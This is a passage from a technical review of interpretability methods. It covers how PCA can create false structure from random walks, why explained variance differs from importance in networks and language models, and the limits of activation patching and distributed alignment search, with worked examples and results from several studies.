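Even when the reported dimension is right, a plot can suggest structure that isn't there. Suppose activity takes 1,000 random steps through 10,000 dimensions, with no preferred direction. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that principal component analysis turns such a walk into a smooth, regular curve.

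1. In a space with so many dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another.
2. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then proportional to the number of steps between them.
3. Principal component analysis depends only on the distances between points, and these now depend only on elapsed time. The position along each component must therefore be a function of time.
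4. For a long walk of *n* steps, the position on the *k*th component at step *t* is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*), and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²*k*²).

The first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. The participation ratio is (π²/6)² divided by π⁴/90, or exactly 2.5. So a process with no preferred directions in a 10,000-dimensional space appears to be two- or three-dimensional.

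The plot looks orderly too. The first two coordinates are proportional to cos *a* and cos 2*a*, where *a* = π*t*/*n*. Since cos 2*a* = 2cos²*a* − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give looping Lissajous curves. A different random walk would give the same curves.

If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the rest behave as before. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied how a network's weights change during training, and found that the variances of the components for an image classifier resembled those of a random walk with drift. The same mathematics applies to activity that wanders over a recording session, provided the activity has many more dimensions than the walk has steps.

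Smooth signals can produce similar curves without being random. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2024) discusses Shinn's work on signals that change smoothly or repeat the same brief event at different delays. If each neuron in a row fires one burst, slightly later than the neuron before it, then how strongly two neurons vary together depends mainly on the delay between their bursts. The principal components are waves, although no neuron oscillates. Dyer and Kording also cite evidence that jPCA, a method designed to find rotations in neural activity, can find them where none exist.

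Researchers can make the same mistake with language models whenever the inputs have an order. If neighbouring years have similar activation vectors, principal component analysis will tend to arrange the century in an arc. The similarity is real, but the arc is little evidence of any further structure. A closed ring of months is better evidence because December has to be close to January, whereas the two ends of the parabola from a random walk never meet.

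### The controls a study needs

The table lists checks that would help to separate the network's contribution from the others.

| Possible source of the result | Control | Result that would point to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Repeat the estimate at many scales, and on simulated data with a known dimension and the same number of points | The difference between layers or conditions persists where the estimator works on the simulated data |
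| Dataset | Match the number of different words and the passages per word, and check how many neighbours share a word | The difference persists with both groups in the same regime |
| Inputs themselves | Run the same inputs through an untrained copy of the network | Only the trained network shows the pattern |
| Task | Calculate the task complexity, then vary the task and the number of units | The dimension stays well below both limits |
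| Smoothness or drift | Apply the same analysis to random activity that is equally smooth | The real activity has fewer dimensions, or a shape that the random activity lacks |

The random activity in the last row needs the same number of units, number of time points and smoothness as the recording. Shuffling each neuron's values in time, as parallel analysis does, isn't enough because it destroys the smoothness that produces the curves.

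Researchers can also find the components using one set of trials and plot a separate set along them. A random walk gives a parabola along its own components but not along those of an independent walk, because the two sets of components point in unrelated directions. Slow drift could still affect both sets of trials in the same way, but presenting the conditions in random order keeps the drift from correlating with the conditions.

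## Whether variance explained shows what a network uses

Even if a study passes all of these controls and a few directions hold most of the variance in a network's activity, the network could still rely on the other directions. Its behaviour depends on what later stages do with the activity, which principal component analysis doesn't measure.

### Spread and readout

The simplest later stage is a linear readout, with output *z* = *w*·*x*, where *x* is the activation vector minus its mean and *w* is the weight vector.

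1. Let *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on be the principal components, each of length 1. The activity is *x* = *c*₁*e*₁ + *c*₂*e*₂ + …, where *c*ᵢ is the position along the *i*th component and has variance λᵢ.
2. The output is therefore *z* = *c*₁(*w*·*e*₁) + *c*₂(*w*·*e*₂) + ….
3. Positions along different principal components are uncorrelated, so the variances of these terms add up. The variance of the output is λ₁(*w*·*e*₁)² + λ₂(*w*·*e*₂)² + ….

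Component *i* contributes λᵢ(*w*·*e*ᵢ)² to the output's variance, whereas variance explained depends only on λᵢ. The two measures rank the components in the same order if the readout gives all of them similar weight, but otherwise they can give completely different rankings.

For example, suppose that a layer represents two independent facts, *a* and *b*, each of which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Its activity is

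*h* = 10*a*·*u* + *b*·*v*

where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length 1. The variances along them are 100 and 1, so the first component holds 100/101, or 99%, of the total, and the participation ratio is 1.02. Any analyst would call this activity one-dimensional. But if the analyst deletes the second component, *h* becomes 10*a*·*u*, which is the same whether *b* is 1 or −1. No readout can then do better than guess *b*, although a readout along *v* had recovered it perfectly.

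A readout can also make up for the difference in strength. With weights of 0.1 along *u* and 1 along *v*, its output is *a* + *b*, and each component contributes a variance of 1.

How much the weakness of *b* matters depends on the noise. If every direction has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a readout still gets *b* right almost every time. If the standard deviation is 1, it gets *b* wrong 16% of the time but almost never gets *a* wrong. Variance is therefore some guide to which signals could be read despite noise, but it doesn't show which of those signals the network uses.

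### One dominant direction in language models

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) proposes a similar formula for language models, in which a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. In GPT-2, whose layers have 768 units, two directions held 90% of the variance after the third block. Salfati kept only the strongest components of the activity in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

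| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Even the last 0.1% of the variance made a threefold difference. Salfati found that GPT-2 was about equally sensitive to noise in every direction, and concluded that importance must be spread widely. That doesn't follow from the formula, because multiplying very unequal variances by a constant sensitivity gives products that are just as unequal.

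A better explanation is that a few unusual tokens produce most of the variance. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have zero. The variance along that direction is 9,900. If all the other directions together have a variance of 100, that direction accounts for 99% of the total. But 99 out of 100 tokens have the same value along it, so all the differences among those tokens are in the remaining 1%.

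Language models do have such extreme values, called massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced that component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%. The component does have some use, since Delisle and Tan cite evidence that removing the weights behind massive activations can severely damage a model. But its share of the variance is a poor measure of how much information it carries.

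Sparse autoencoders have the same problem because they are trained to reconstruct variance. If one component holds 99.9% of the variance, an autoencoder can reconstruct it perfectly, miss a third of the rest, and still explain about 99.97% of the total. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. The remedy was to remove that component before training and add it back afterwards. In the models with the most dominant components, the resulting autoencoders did up to 44% less damage when their reconstructions replaced the model's own activity.

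According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), direct comparisons found that principal components were worse than most alternatives at steering language models and detecting concepts, though they sometimes beat sparse autoencoders at finding where a model handles something.

### Two features learned equally well

Massive activations are an extreme case, but ordinary training can also give equally useful features very different shares of the variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report two features. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which depends on all four at once.

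The networks learned both features perfectly, even for new lists. In the layer just before the output, both features had the same role, each determining one answer through a linear readout. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one for only about 5%, according to a later summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

On a plot of the first two components, the activity formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but on the hard feature it stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Yet only two directions in that layer can affect the answers, because there are only two readouts. Principal component analysis didn't find them because it doesn't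 use the readout weights.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the network used the weak signal. They measured the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, then shifted the activity by a multiple of that difference, in either direction. This could reverse the network's answer for either feature without affecting its answer for the other. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a smaller shift, as expected if larger readout weights compensate for the weak signal.

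Part of the imbalance came from the order in which the networks learned the features. They normally learned the easy feature first, and its share of the variance kept growing long after they had learned it. Teaching them the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it.

The rest of the gap arose because a network can compute a hard feature in more than one way. To compute the exclusive-or of two inputs, for example, it can work out whether at least one input is on and whether both are on, then combine the results. Or it can detect "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately. These intermediate results produce different patterns of activity, and neither can be converted into the other. A network may mix the two methods, so much of the activity that helps to compute the feature doesn't track the feature's final value. When the researchers taught the hard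 feature first and also counted all activity related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

Rarer features also explained less variance than common ones, and in transformers, features that the model had to report later in its output explained less than those it reported earlier. But the bias doesn't always favour the easy feature. In ResNet image classifiers trained to identify both an object's shape and its colour, shape explained more variance, although the networks learned colour faster. In some small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the hard feature explained slightly more variance. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that weaker signals are always the more complicated ones.

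### Networks that look alike

The same bias affects comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between a network's activation vectors for each pair of inputs, repeats this for a second network, and correlates the two sets of distances.

Comparing distances between states can miss a weakly represented variable, such as *b* in the code *h* = 10*a*·*u* + *b*·*v*. The code has four possible states, which make six pairs. The squared distance is 4 for pairs that differ only in *b*, 400 for pairs that differ only in *a*, and 404 for pairs that differ in both. These squared distances have a correlation of more than 0.999 with those of a network that represents only *a*, and −0.49 with those of a network that represents only *b*. The two single-variable networks have a correlation of −0.50 with each other, so including *b* in the code barely changes the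 result. If *a* and *b* had equal strength in the code, the correlation with each single-variable network would be 0.5.

Lampinen and colleagues found that trained networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In some cases, two networks trained on the same hard features looked less like each other than like a network trained on easier features of the same inputs. Using the angle between vectors instead of straight-line distance gave similar results.

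Neuroscientists often judge AI models by how well the models' activity predicts brain activity. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that very different models may score about equally well because simple features dominate the activity of them all. They present this as a possibility, since nobody knows whether simple features also dominate brain activity.

Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version for addition encrypts each digit by adding a secret random digit and keeping only the last digit of the sum. With secret digits of 6 and 8, the numbers 3 and 4 become 9 and 2. A computer that knows neither the original numbers nor the secret digits adds 9 and 2 and keeps the last digit, 1. Someone who knows the secret digits subtracts both from 1 to get −13, then adds 20 to get back to a single digit, 7, which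 is the sum of 3 and 4. To anyone else, the encrypted digits look random whatever the inputs are.

Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication on encrypted data, so it can carry out any calculation built from the two. It proves that a system can compute systematically without any internal pattern an observer could recognise. It doesn't suggest that brains or language models work this way. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, and that the need for efficiency may favour simpler codes in real networks.

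### Finding a reward by tracking position

The networks with two features were small and had no feedback. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) studies recurrent networks, the kind for which the low-rank theory was developed, on a task that needs continuous precision. An artificial agent moves along a track 200 units long and earns a reward by stopping between positions 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or go, and if it goes, it moves at a random speed. On half of the trials, a cue signals that the agent is in the reward zone, and on the rest it must work out its position by adding up its speeds.

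The agent's recurrent network had 512 units and learned the task by reinforcement learning. The first two principal components of its activity formed a loop that encoded the agent's position on the track. To test whether the network used this loop, Hawes and Nolan held chosen components at fixed values and let the network run on the altered activity. When they fixed the first two components at values typical of positions far from the reward, the agent never stopped on the track. When they used values from just before or inside the reward zone, it stopped everywhere. The loop therefore controls stopping, but the rest of the study showed that these two dimensions do not fully explain the behaviour.

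Keeping only the four strongest components and holding the rest at their averages was enough to track position, but the agent performed poorly. The agent needed 15 components to collect more than 99% of the rewards, and more than 35 to do so at speeds it hadn't experienced in training. The sixth component accounted for 4.1% of the variance and had little effect on how accurately the activity represented position, yet fixing it at its average reduced rewards on trials without the cue by 93%. The altered activity stayed within its normal range, so the intervention hadn't simply pushed the network into an abnormal state. Networks with other designs and starting weights gave similar results.

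To examine the connections, Hawes and Nolan then split the trained weight matrix into a sum of outer products, or modes, ordered by strength. The first two modes were on average about five times as strong as the mean of the rest, and they pushed activity along almost the same directions as the first two principal components. So the low-rank theory was right about where the loop came from. A network rebuilt from the five strongest modes earned over 75% of the rewards, and on trials without the cue its first stops were in the right area. However, it often stopped again after the reward zone. The network needed at least 224 modes to earn more than 99% of the rewards.

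The weaker modes corrected errors in the network's estimate of the agent's position. When Hawes and Nolan changed the agent's speed for a single step, the estimate overshot or undershot, then returned to the correct value on the next step. If they removed all but the two strongest modes before that correction, the estimate stayed wrong. Removing the weaker modes' connections to either of the two strongest modes reduced rewards to zero on trials run at half the usual speed without the cue.

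A signal this small can still determine whether the agent gets the reward. If the agent's estimate of its distance from the start is always 6% too low, the agent is at position 106 when its estimate reaches 100, so it misses the reward zone. The error has only 0.36% (0.06²) as much variance as position itself, and a signal that corrected it could be just as small.

The result also held in a two-dimensional maze, where the first two components explained 66% of the variance. With 64 modes, the agent earned all the rewards it could, but it took inefficient routes and its activity represented position less accurately.

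These experiments show what the trained networks depended on, which may be more than the task requires. A network trained from the start with only five modes might have found another way to correct its errors. Hawes and Nolan also leave open whether brains divide the work this way.

### When variance is a good guide

In defence of low-dimensional explanations, the leading components did control the agent's behaviour. An analyst who looked only at the two strongest would have correctly identified what they represent and how they affect stopping. Lampinen and colleagues' networks also used the easy feature. Hawes and Nolan accept that low-rank descriptions seem sufficient for many simpler tasks, such as sorting stimuli into categories or choosing between a few actions. In those tasks, a small error often leaves the choice unchanged, whereas errors accumulate when an agent adds up its speeds.

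How well variance explained shows what a network uses also depends on the size of the readout weights. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* expresses the output as the product of the weight vector's length, the activation vector's length, and the correlation between the two vectors. Suppose the output has to be 1 and the activation vector has a length of 10. If the weight vector has a length of 0.1, the correlation must be 1, so the activity has to point in the readout direction. If the weight vector has a length of 1, the correlation only has to be 0.1, so most of the activity can point elsewhere.

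The study confirmed this by training networks to produce a signal that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise. With small output weights, the two strongest components reconstructed the output almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.99). With large weights, the two strongest components contained almost none of the output (*R*² = 0.005), and a good reconstruction took eight. Yet the two networks had nearly the same dimension, with 90% of the variance in four components for small weights and five for large. In the network with large weights, the two strongest components rotated in the same direction for both outputs, so a plot of them would have suggested the wrong solution to the task. Standard software starts training with large output weights by default, so this problem may be common in the networks that neuroscientists use as models.

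Even there, the strong components kept the rhythm going, and a weaker signal turned it into the required movement. Pushing the activity along the strong components permanently shifted the timing of the output, while pushing it along the output weights had little lasting effect.

In monkeys, the correlation between motor cortex activity and the best readout of hand velocity was only 0.04 to 0.07 when the animals turned a pedal by hand. It was 0.17 to 0.23 when they controlled a cursor through a brain–computer interface. Experimenters choose the readout for such interfaces and usually build it from the leading components, as Sadtler and colleagues did, which is partly why variance is a good guide in those experiments. Still, in the pedalling data, reconstructing hand velocity took only 70–80% as many components as reaching 90% of the variance, so the usual 90% threshold wouldn't have discarded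 the movement signal.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing unexpected complex encoding but simple decoding mechanisms in motor cortex*, also found support for both sides. They used a neural network to separate movement-related activity from other activity in recordings from three monkeys. Between 7 and 13 dimensions held 90% of the movement-related variance, and the strongest components of the original recordings consisted mostly of movement-related activity. But the weaker components also contained a lot of information about movement, which other activity had hidden, and including them improved predictions of fine changes in speed. The network was trained partly to predict movement, so it could in principle have added information about movement that wasn't in the recordings. The team argues that it didn't, because the activity left over after the separation contained little information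 about movement and the method recovered the right signals from simulated data.

There is therefore good evidence, in simple tasks and in some demanding ones, that the network needs what the leading components do. There is much less evidence that the remaining components are noise, or that the number of components required to explain 90% of the variance is the number the network needs.

### Weighting directions by their use

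One remedy is to include the readout in the measure. For a single linear readout with known weights *w*, λᵢ(*w*·*e*ᵢ)² does this exactly. In *h* = 10*a*·*u* + *b*·*v*, it assigns all the importance to the first component when the readout is *a* and to the second when the readout is *b*.

If the weights are unknown, an analyst can still measure how easily a linear readout could recover a variable from the activity. In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) project the activity onto random directions. They find the smallest number of directions for which, at least half the time, some linear readout recovers a variable, such as an object's size, to within a chosen error. The fewer directions needed, the more efficient the code. In recordings from macaques, this number fell from the raw image to the visual area V4 and again from V4 to the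 inferior temporal cortex, for both the size and the position of objects. Counting principal components can't show that these variables had become easier to read out.

Researchers can also use measures of this kind to improve a network. In *Task-Relevant Covariance from Manifold Capacity Theory Improves Robustness in Deep Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chung (2024) identified the directions that help separate categories and rescaled the activity along them. This made simulated classifiers more accurate on data that differed from their training data.

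Another approach is to fit a small circuit to both the activity and the behaviour. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* did this for a 50-unit network trained on the cued colour-or-motion task that Mante's monkeys performed. Earlier methods, which looked for directions correlated with each task variable, had found little suppression of the irrelevant stimulus. In the fitted circuit, which had only eight units and accounted for 96% of the variance, the cue clearly inhibited the irrelevant stimulus. The team then changed the matching connections in the large network, and its choices changed as the small circuit had predicted. In this case a low-dimensional explanation was right, but finding it required information about behaviour as well as activity.

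These measures can detect only what is relevant to the outputs the analyst includes. If nobody had tested the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, a measure weighted by the readout of the easy feature would have missed the hard one too. Ignoring variance isn't a solution either, because many low-variance directions are noise.

In a recurrent network, a direction can also matter without affecting the current output. If the network is linear with weight matrix *W*, activity along *e*ᵢ changes the output by *w*·*e*ᵢ now and by *w*·*We*ᵢ one step later, and the first number can be zero when the second is large. Hawes and Nolan's weak modes worked this way, correcting the position estimate that determined the agent's next decision. To measure their importance, an analyst has to follow their effects through later steps, which requires either the network's weights or experiments that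 disturb its activity.

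## Whether changing a subspace proves that the network uses it

Researchers can test whether a network depends on a direction by changing the activity along it and watching the output. Hawes and Nolan did this when they held components of their navigation networks fixed, as did Engels and colleagues when they moved a weekday along its circle. (Sadtler and colleagues instead changed how monkeys' activity moved a cursor.)

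Interventions can support three claims about a direction. It is sufficient if setting the activity along it to a new value changes the output as expected. It is necessary if the network fails at the task when activity along it can't vary. The network normally uses it if differences along it cause differences in the output during ordinary runs. A direction can be sufficient without being normally used, just as hot-wiring can start a car that the driver usually starts with a key.

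### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a network into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the state of one component, such as the output of a layer.
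2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replace that component's state with the saved one.
3. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

Subspace patching replaces only part of the state. Let *a* be the saved state, *b* the state in the second run, and *v* a direction of length 1. The patched state is

*b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*) *v*

Its position along *v* comes from the first run, and everything perpendicular to *v* stays as it was in the second.

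Researchers seldom know *v* in advance, so they often learn it with distributed alignment search. They first propose a simple causal model of how the network does the task, for instance that it finds which of two names appears twice and then outputs the other one. The causal model predicts how the output would change if one of the model's variables took its value from a different input. Gradient descent then adjusts *v* until patching along it produces the predicted change. Researchers commonly score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the predicted answer.

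This training rewards any direction that changes the output in the right way, including directions that the network doesn't normally rely on.

### Driving a dormant direction

Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output therefore equals the input, which reaches it through the third unit. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because changing it would affect the output but it is always zero.

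The direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant units. We now patch along *v* from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

1. The two hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Their positions along *v* are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The difference, 4/√2, comes entirely from the disconnected unit.
3. Moving by 4/√2 along *v* adds 2 to each of the first two units, so the patched state is (3, 2, 1).
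4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5.

The patch works perfectly, but the unit that normally carries the signal still has its old value. The dormant unit has a value of 2, which no input can produce. Patching either of the first two units alone would have had no effect.

The team found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone. The right next word is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. According to earlier work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. The feedforward network in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Its 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions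 of their activity have no effect on later layers.

Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in these hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much this reduced the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. A 100% reduction would mean that the two names scored equally on average.

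| Where they patched | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of the feedforward network | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feedforward network, patching the learned direction cut the difference by almost half, while patching all the hidden units slightly raised the model's confidence in the right name. Most of the direction's effect depended on its disconnected part. The team tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, so its effect wasn't limited to the training examples. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

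The residual stream direction passed the same test. The heads in layers 7 and 8 wrote to it, and it had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction the name-picking heads were most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. These results are good evidence that the network normally uses the direction, because they identify both the source of the signal and the components that read it. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for subspaces in the residual stream because every update at a token position passes through it, so no signal there can bypass the patch.

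The illusion also affects attempts to find where a network stores facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in a feedforward layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated the effect. The team also showed that such patches are closely related to a method that edits facts with a rank-one change to a layer's weights. This may explain why such edits can succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

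### Whether the effect is an illusion

The same numbers could also arise if the feedforward layer contains two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. In the three-unit network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out but consider it unlikely. Their argument implies that almost every feedforward layer between two communicating components contains such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task.

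Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a network's ordinary activity usually varies partly along directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine representation can have a disconnected part.

To demonstrate this, they applied the test to the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part keeps 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the true pathway. Rescaling that part to length 1 restores the full effect. But the corresponding part of the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% without rescaling and also restores the full effect with it, so neither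 version of the test identifies the true pathway in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer's axes swaps the roles of the directions. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activity of different components.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The 46.7% reduction in logit difference changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A model that lowers its probability for one of two names from 50.5% to 50.25% also halves its logit difference, without changing its answer. However, GPT-2 started from average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and reducing the logit difference by 46.7% lowers those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a substantial effect for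 a single component, since three like it would change the answer.

The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger, because the team trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction could mean "give the other answer" and would be unlikely to work for any other fact.

Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure". That phrase reasonably describes what a network can do when someone changes its state, but these cases don't show that the network uses that structure on ordinary inputs.

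### When a part has more effect than the whole

The learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole state that contains it (140.7% against 123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the saved state and the one it replaces, and let *w* be the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction.

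1. Patching the whole state moves it by Δ. To first order, meaning that the output responds in proportion to the movement, the output changes by *w*·Δ.
2. Patching along a direction *d* of length 1 moves the state by (*d*·Δ)*d*, so the output changes by (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ).
3. For a complete set of perpendicular directions, these changes add up to *w*·Δ, because their sum is the same dot product written along different axes.

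The effects of perpendicular parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has an effect of 6 and the whole has an effect of 2, the rest must have an effect of −4. The part has a larger effect than the whole only because the experimenter left out activity that pushes the output in the opposite direction, so the larger effect doesn't show that the part is a purer version of the signal.

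Patching has the largest effect along the direction halfway between Δ and *w*. If the angle between them is θ, this effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of patching the whole state. For example, if Δ is (1, 0) and *w* is (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1, the halfway direction has an effect of about 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it contributes about −0.21. If Δ and *w* are at right angles, patching the whole state doesn't change the output, but patching the halfway direction does. The halfway direction then combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one, as in Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

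Distributed alignment search usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the target answer. Training therefore favours directions with inflated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this inflation in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using 90 tasks on subjects such as grammar, sentiment and facts about cities. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input, which they call the total effect.

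In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction could have an effect larger than the total effect, and the learned direction did in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total, depending on the model. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the average state change and the gradient was 79.7°, and the formula allows an effect 3.3 times the total at that angle. When the researchers changed only the loss, training the direction to match the total effect instead of making its effect as large as possible, its effect was typically within 3% of the total.

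In six smaller models, they compared the effects of patching a learned direction and patching the whole state at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and part of the sentence. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect. Training the direction to match the whole state's effect at each combination removed most of the excess here too.

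Much of the excess came from changes in attention. Patching along a learned direction can make later tokens attend more to the patched position, even when copying the whole state wouldn't. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their original values, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while whole-state patches kept 90% of their summed effect.

Inflated effects can distort comparisons between methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods of locating concepts by how strongly their interventions change the output, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the higher scores to the training objective, not to a more accurate choice of location.

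### Comparing the part with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned effect.

1. Patch the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and take the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of the reference. If it is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about that place.
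3. If the reference isn't reliably above zero, don't interpret the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", where the output is the model's choice between "great" and "terrible". Each effect is given as a multiple of the total effect.

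| Patched state | Whole state | Learned direction | Share of learned effect that freezing attention removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 88% |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

"Cherished" at layer 10 appears more important than "sweet" at layer 2 when judged by the learned directions alone, but patching the whole states reverses the order.

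The check measures the size of an effect, and a direction can be correct even if its effect is inflated. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream is probably an example. Patching the whole state measures only the net effect, so it misses two real signals that cancel each other. The additivity result covers only perpendicular parts and small changes, so it doesn't apply to the overlapping entries of a sparse autoencoder, although the whole state is still a useful reference for them.

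A small effect can also mislead, because a part can belong to a mechanism without being sufficient alone. Wu and colleagues trained a direction separately in each attention head of GPT-2's layer 8, and changing the direction in any single head did not change the model's answer. Changing a direction in the heads' combined output did so in about 48% of cases.

### Steering along a curve

Moving a network's state along a learned direction can work by producing states that the network never normally reaches. Another approach is to fit a curve to the states that ordinary inputs produce, then move the network's state along that curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) does this in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?"

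They took activation vectors from layer 28 of the model's 32, kept the 64 strongest principal components, and averaged the vectors for questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages to get the activation manifold. They then averaged the model's answer probabilities in the same way and fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold. For weekdays, both curves were loops with the days in order. The behaviour manifold was a loop because the model gave most of its probability to the right day and most of the remainder to the neighbouring days.

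Distances along the two curves were closely related, whereas straight-line distances between activation vectors matched the output distances less well. The team then steered the model in 50 steps from each answer's average state to every other answer's. For each path, they added up how far the output probabilities departed from the behaviour manifold. A lower total means the outputs stayed closer to the model's normal behaviour.

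| Task | Correlation with output distance: along the curve | Correlation with output distance: straight line | Total departure: steering along the curve | Total departure: steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, straight-line steering departed 2.8 times as far as steering along the curve. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday, then Wednesday, the most likely answer along the way. On a straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. A straight path between opposite sides of a loop passes near the centre, where the network's states don't ordinarily lie.

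The team also worked backwards, choosing a path along the behaviour manifold and searching for activation vectors that would produce it. For weekdays, the paths they found matched the activation manifold with an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker (0.47 against 0.24). The search covered only the 32 strongest components, so it couldn't have found a path through weaker directions.

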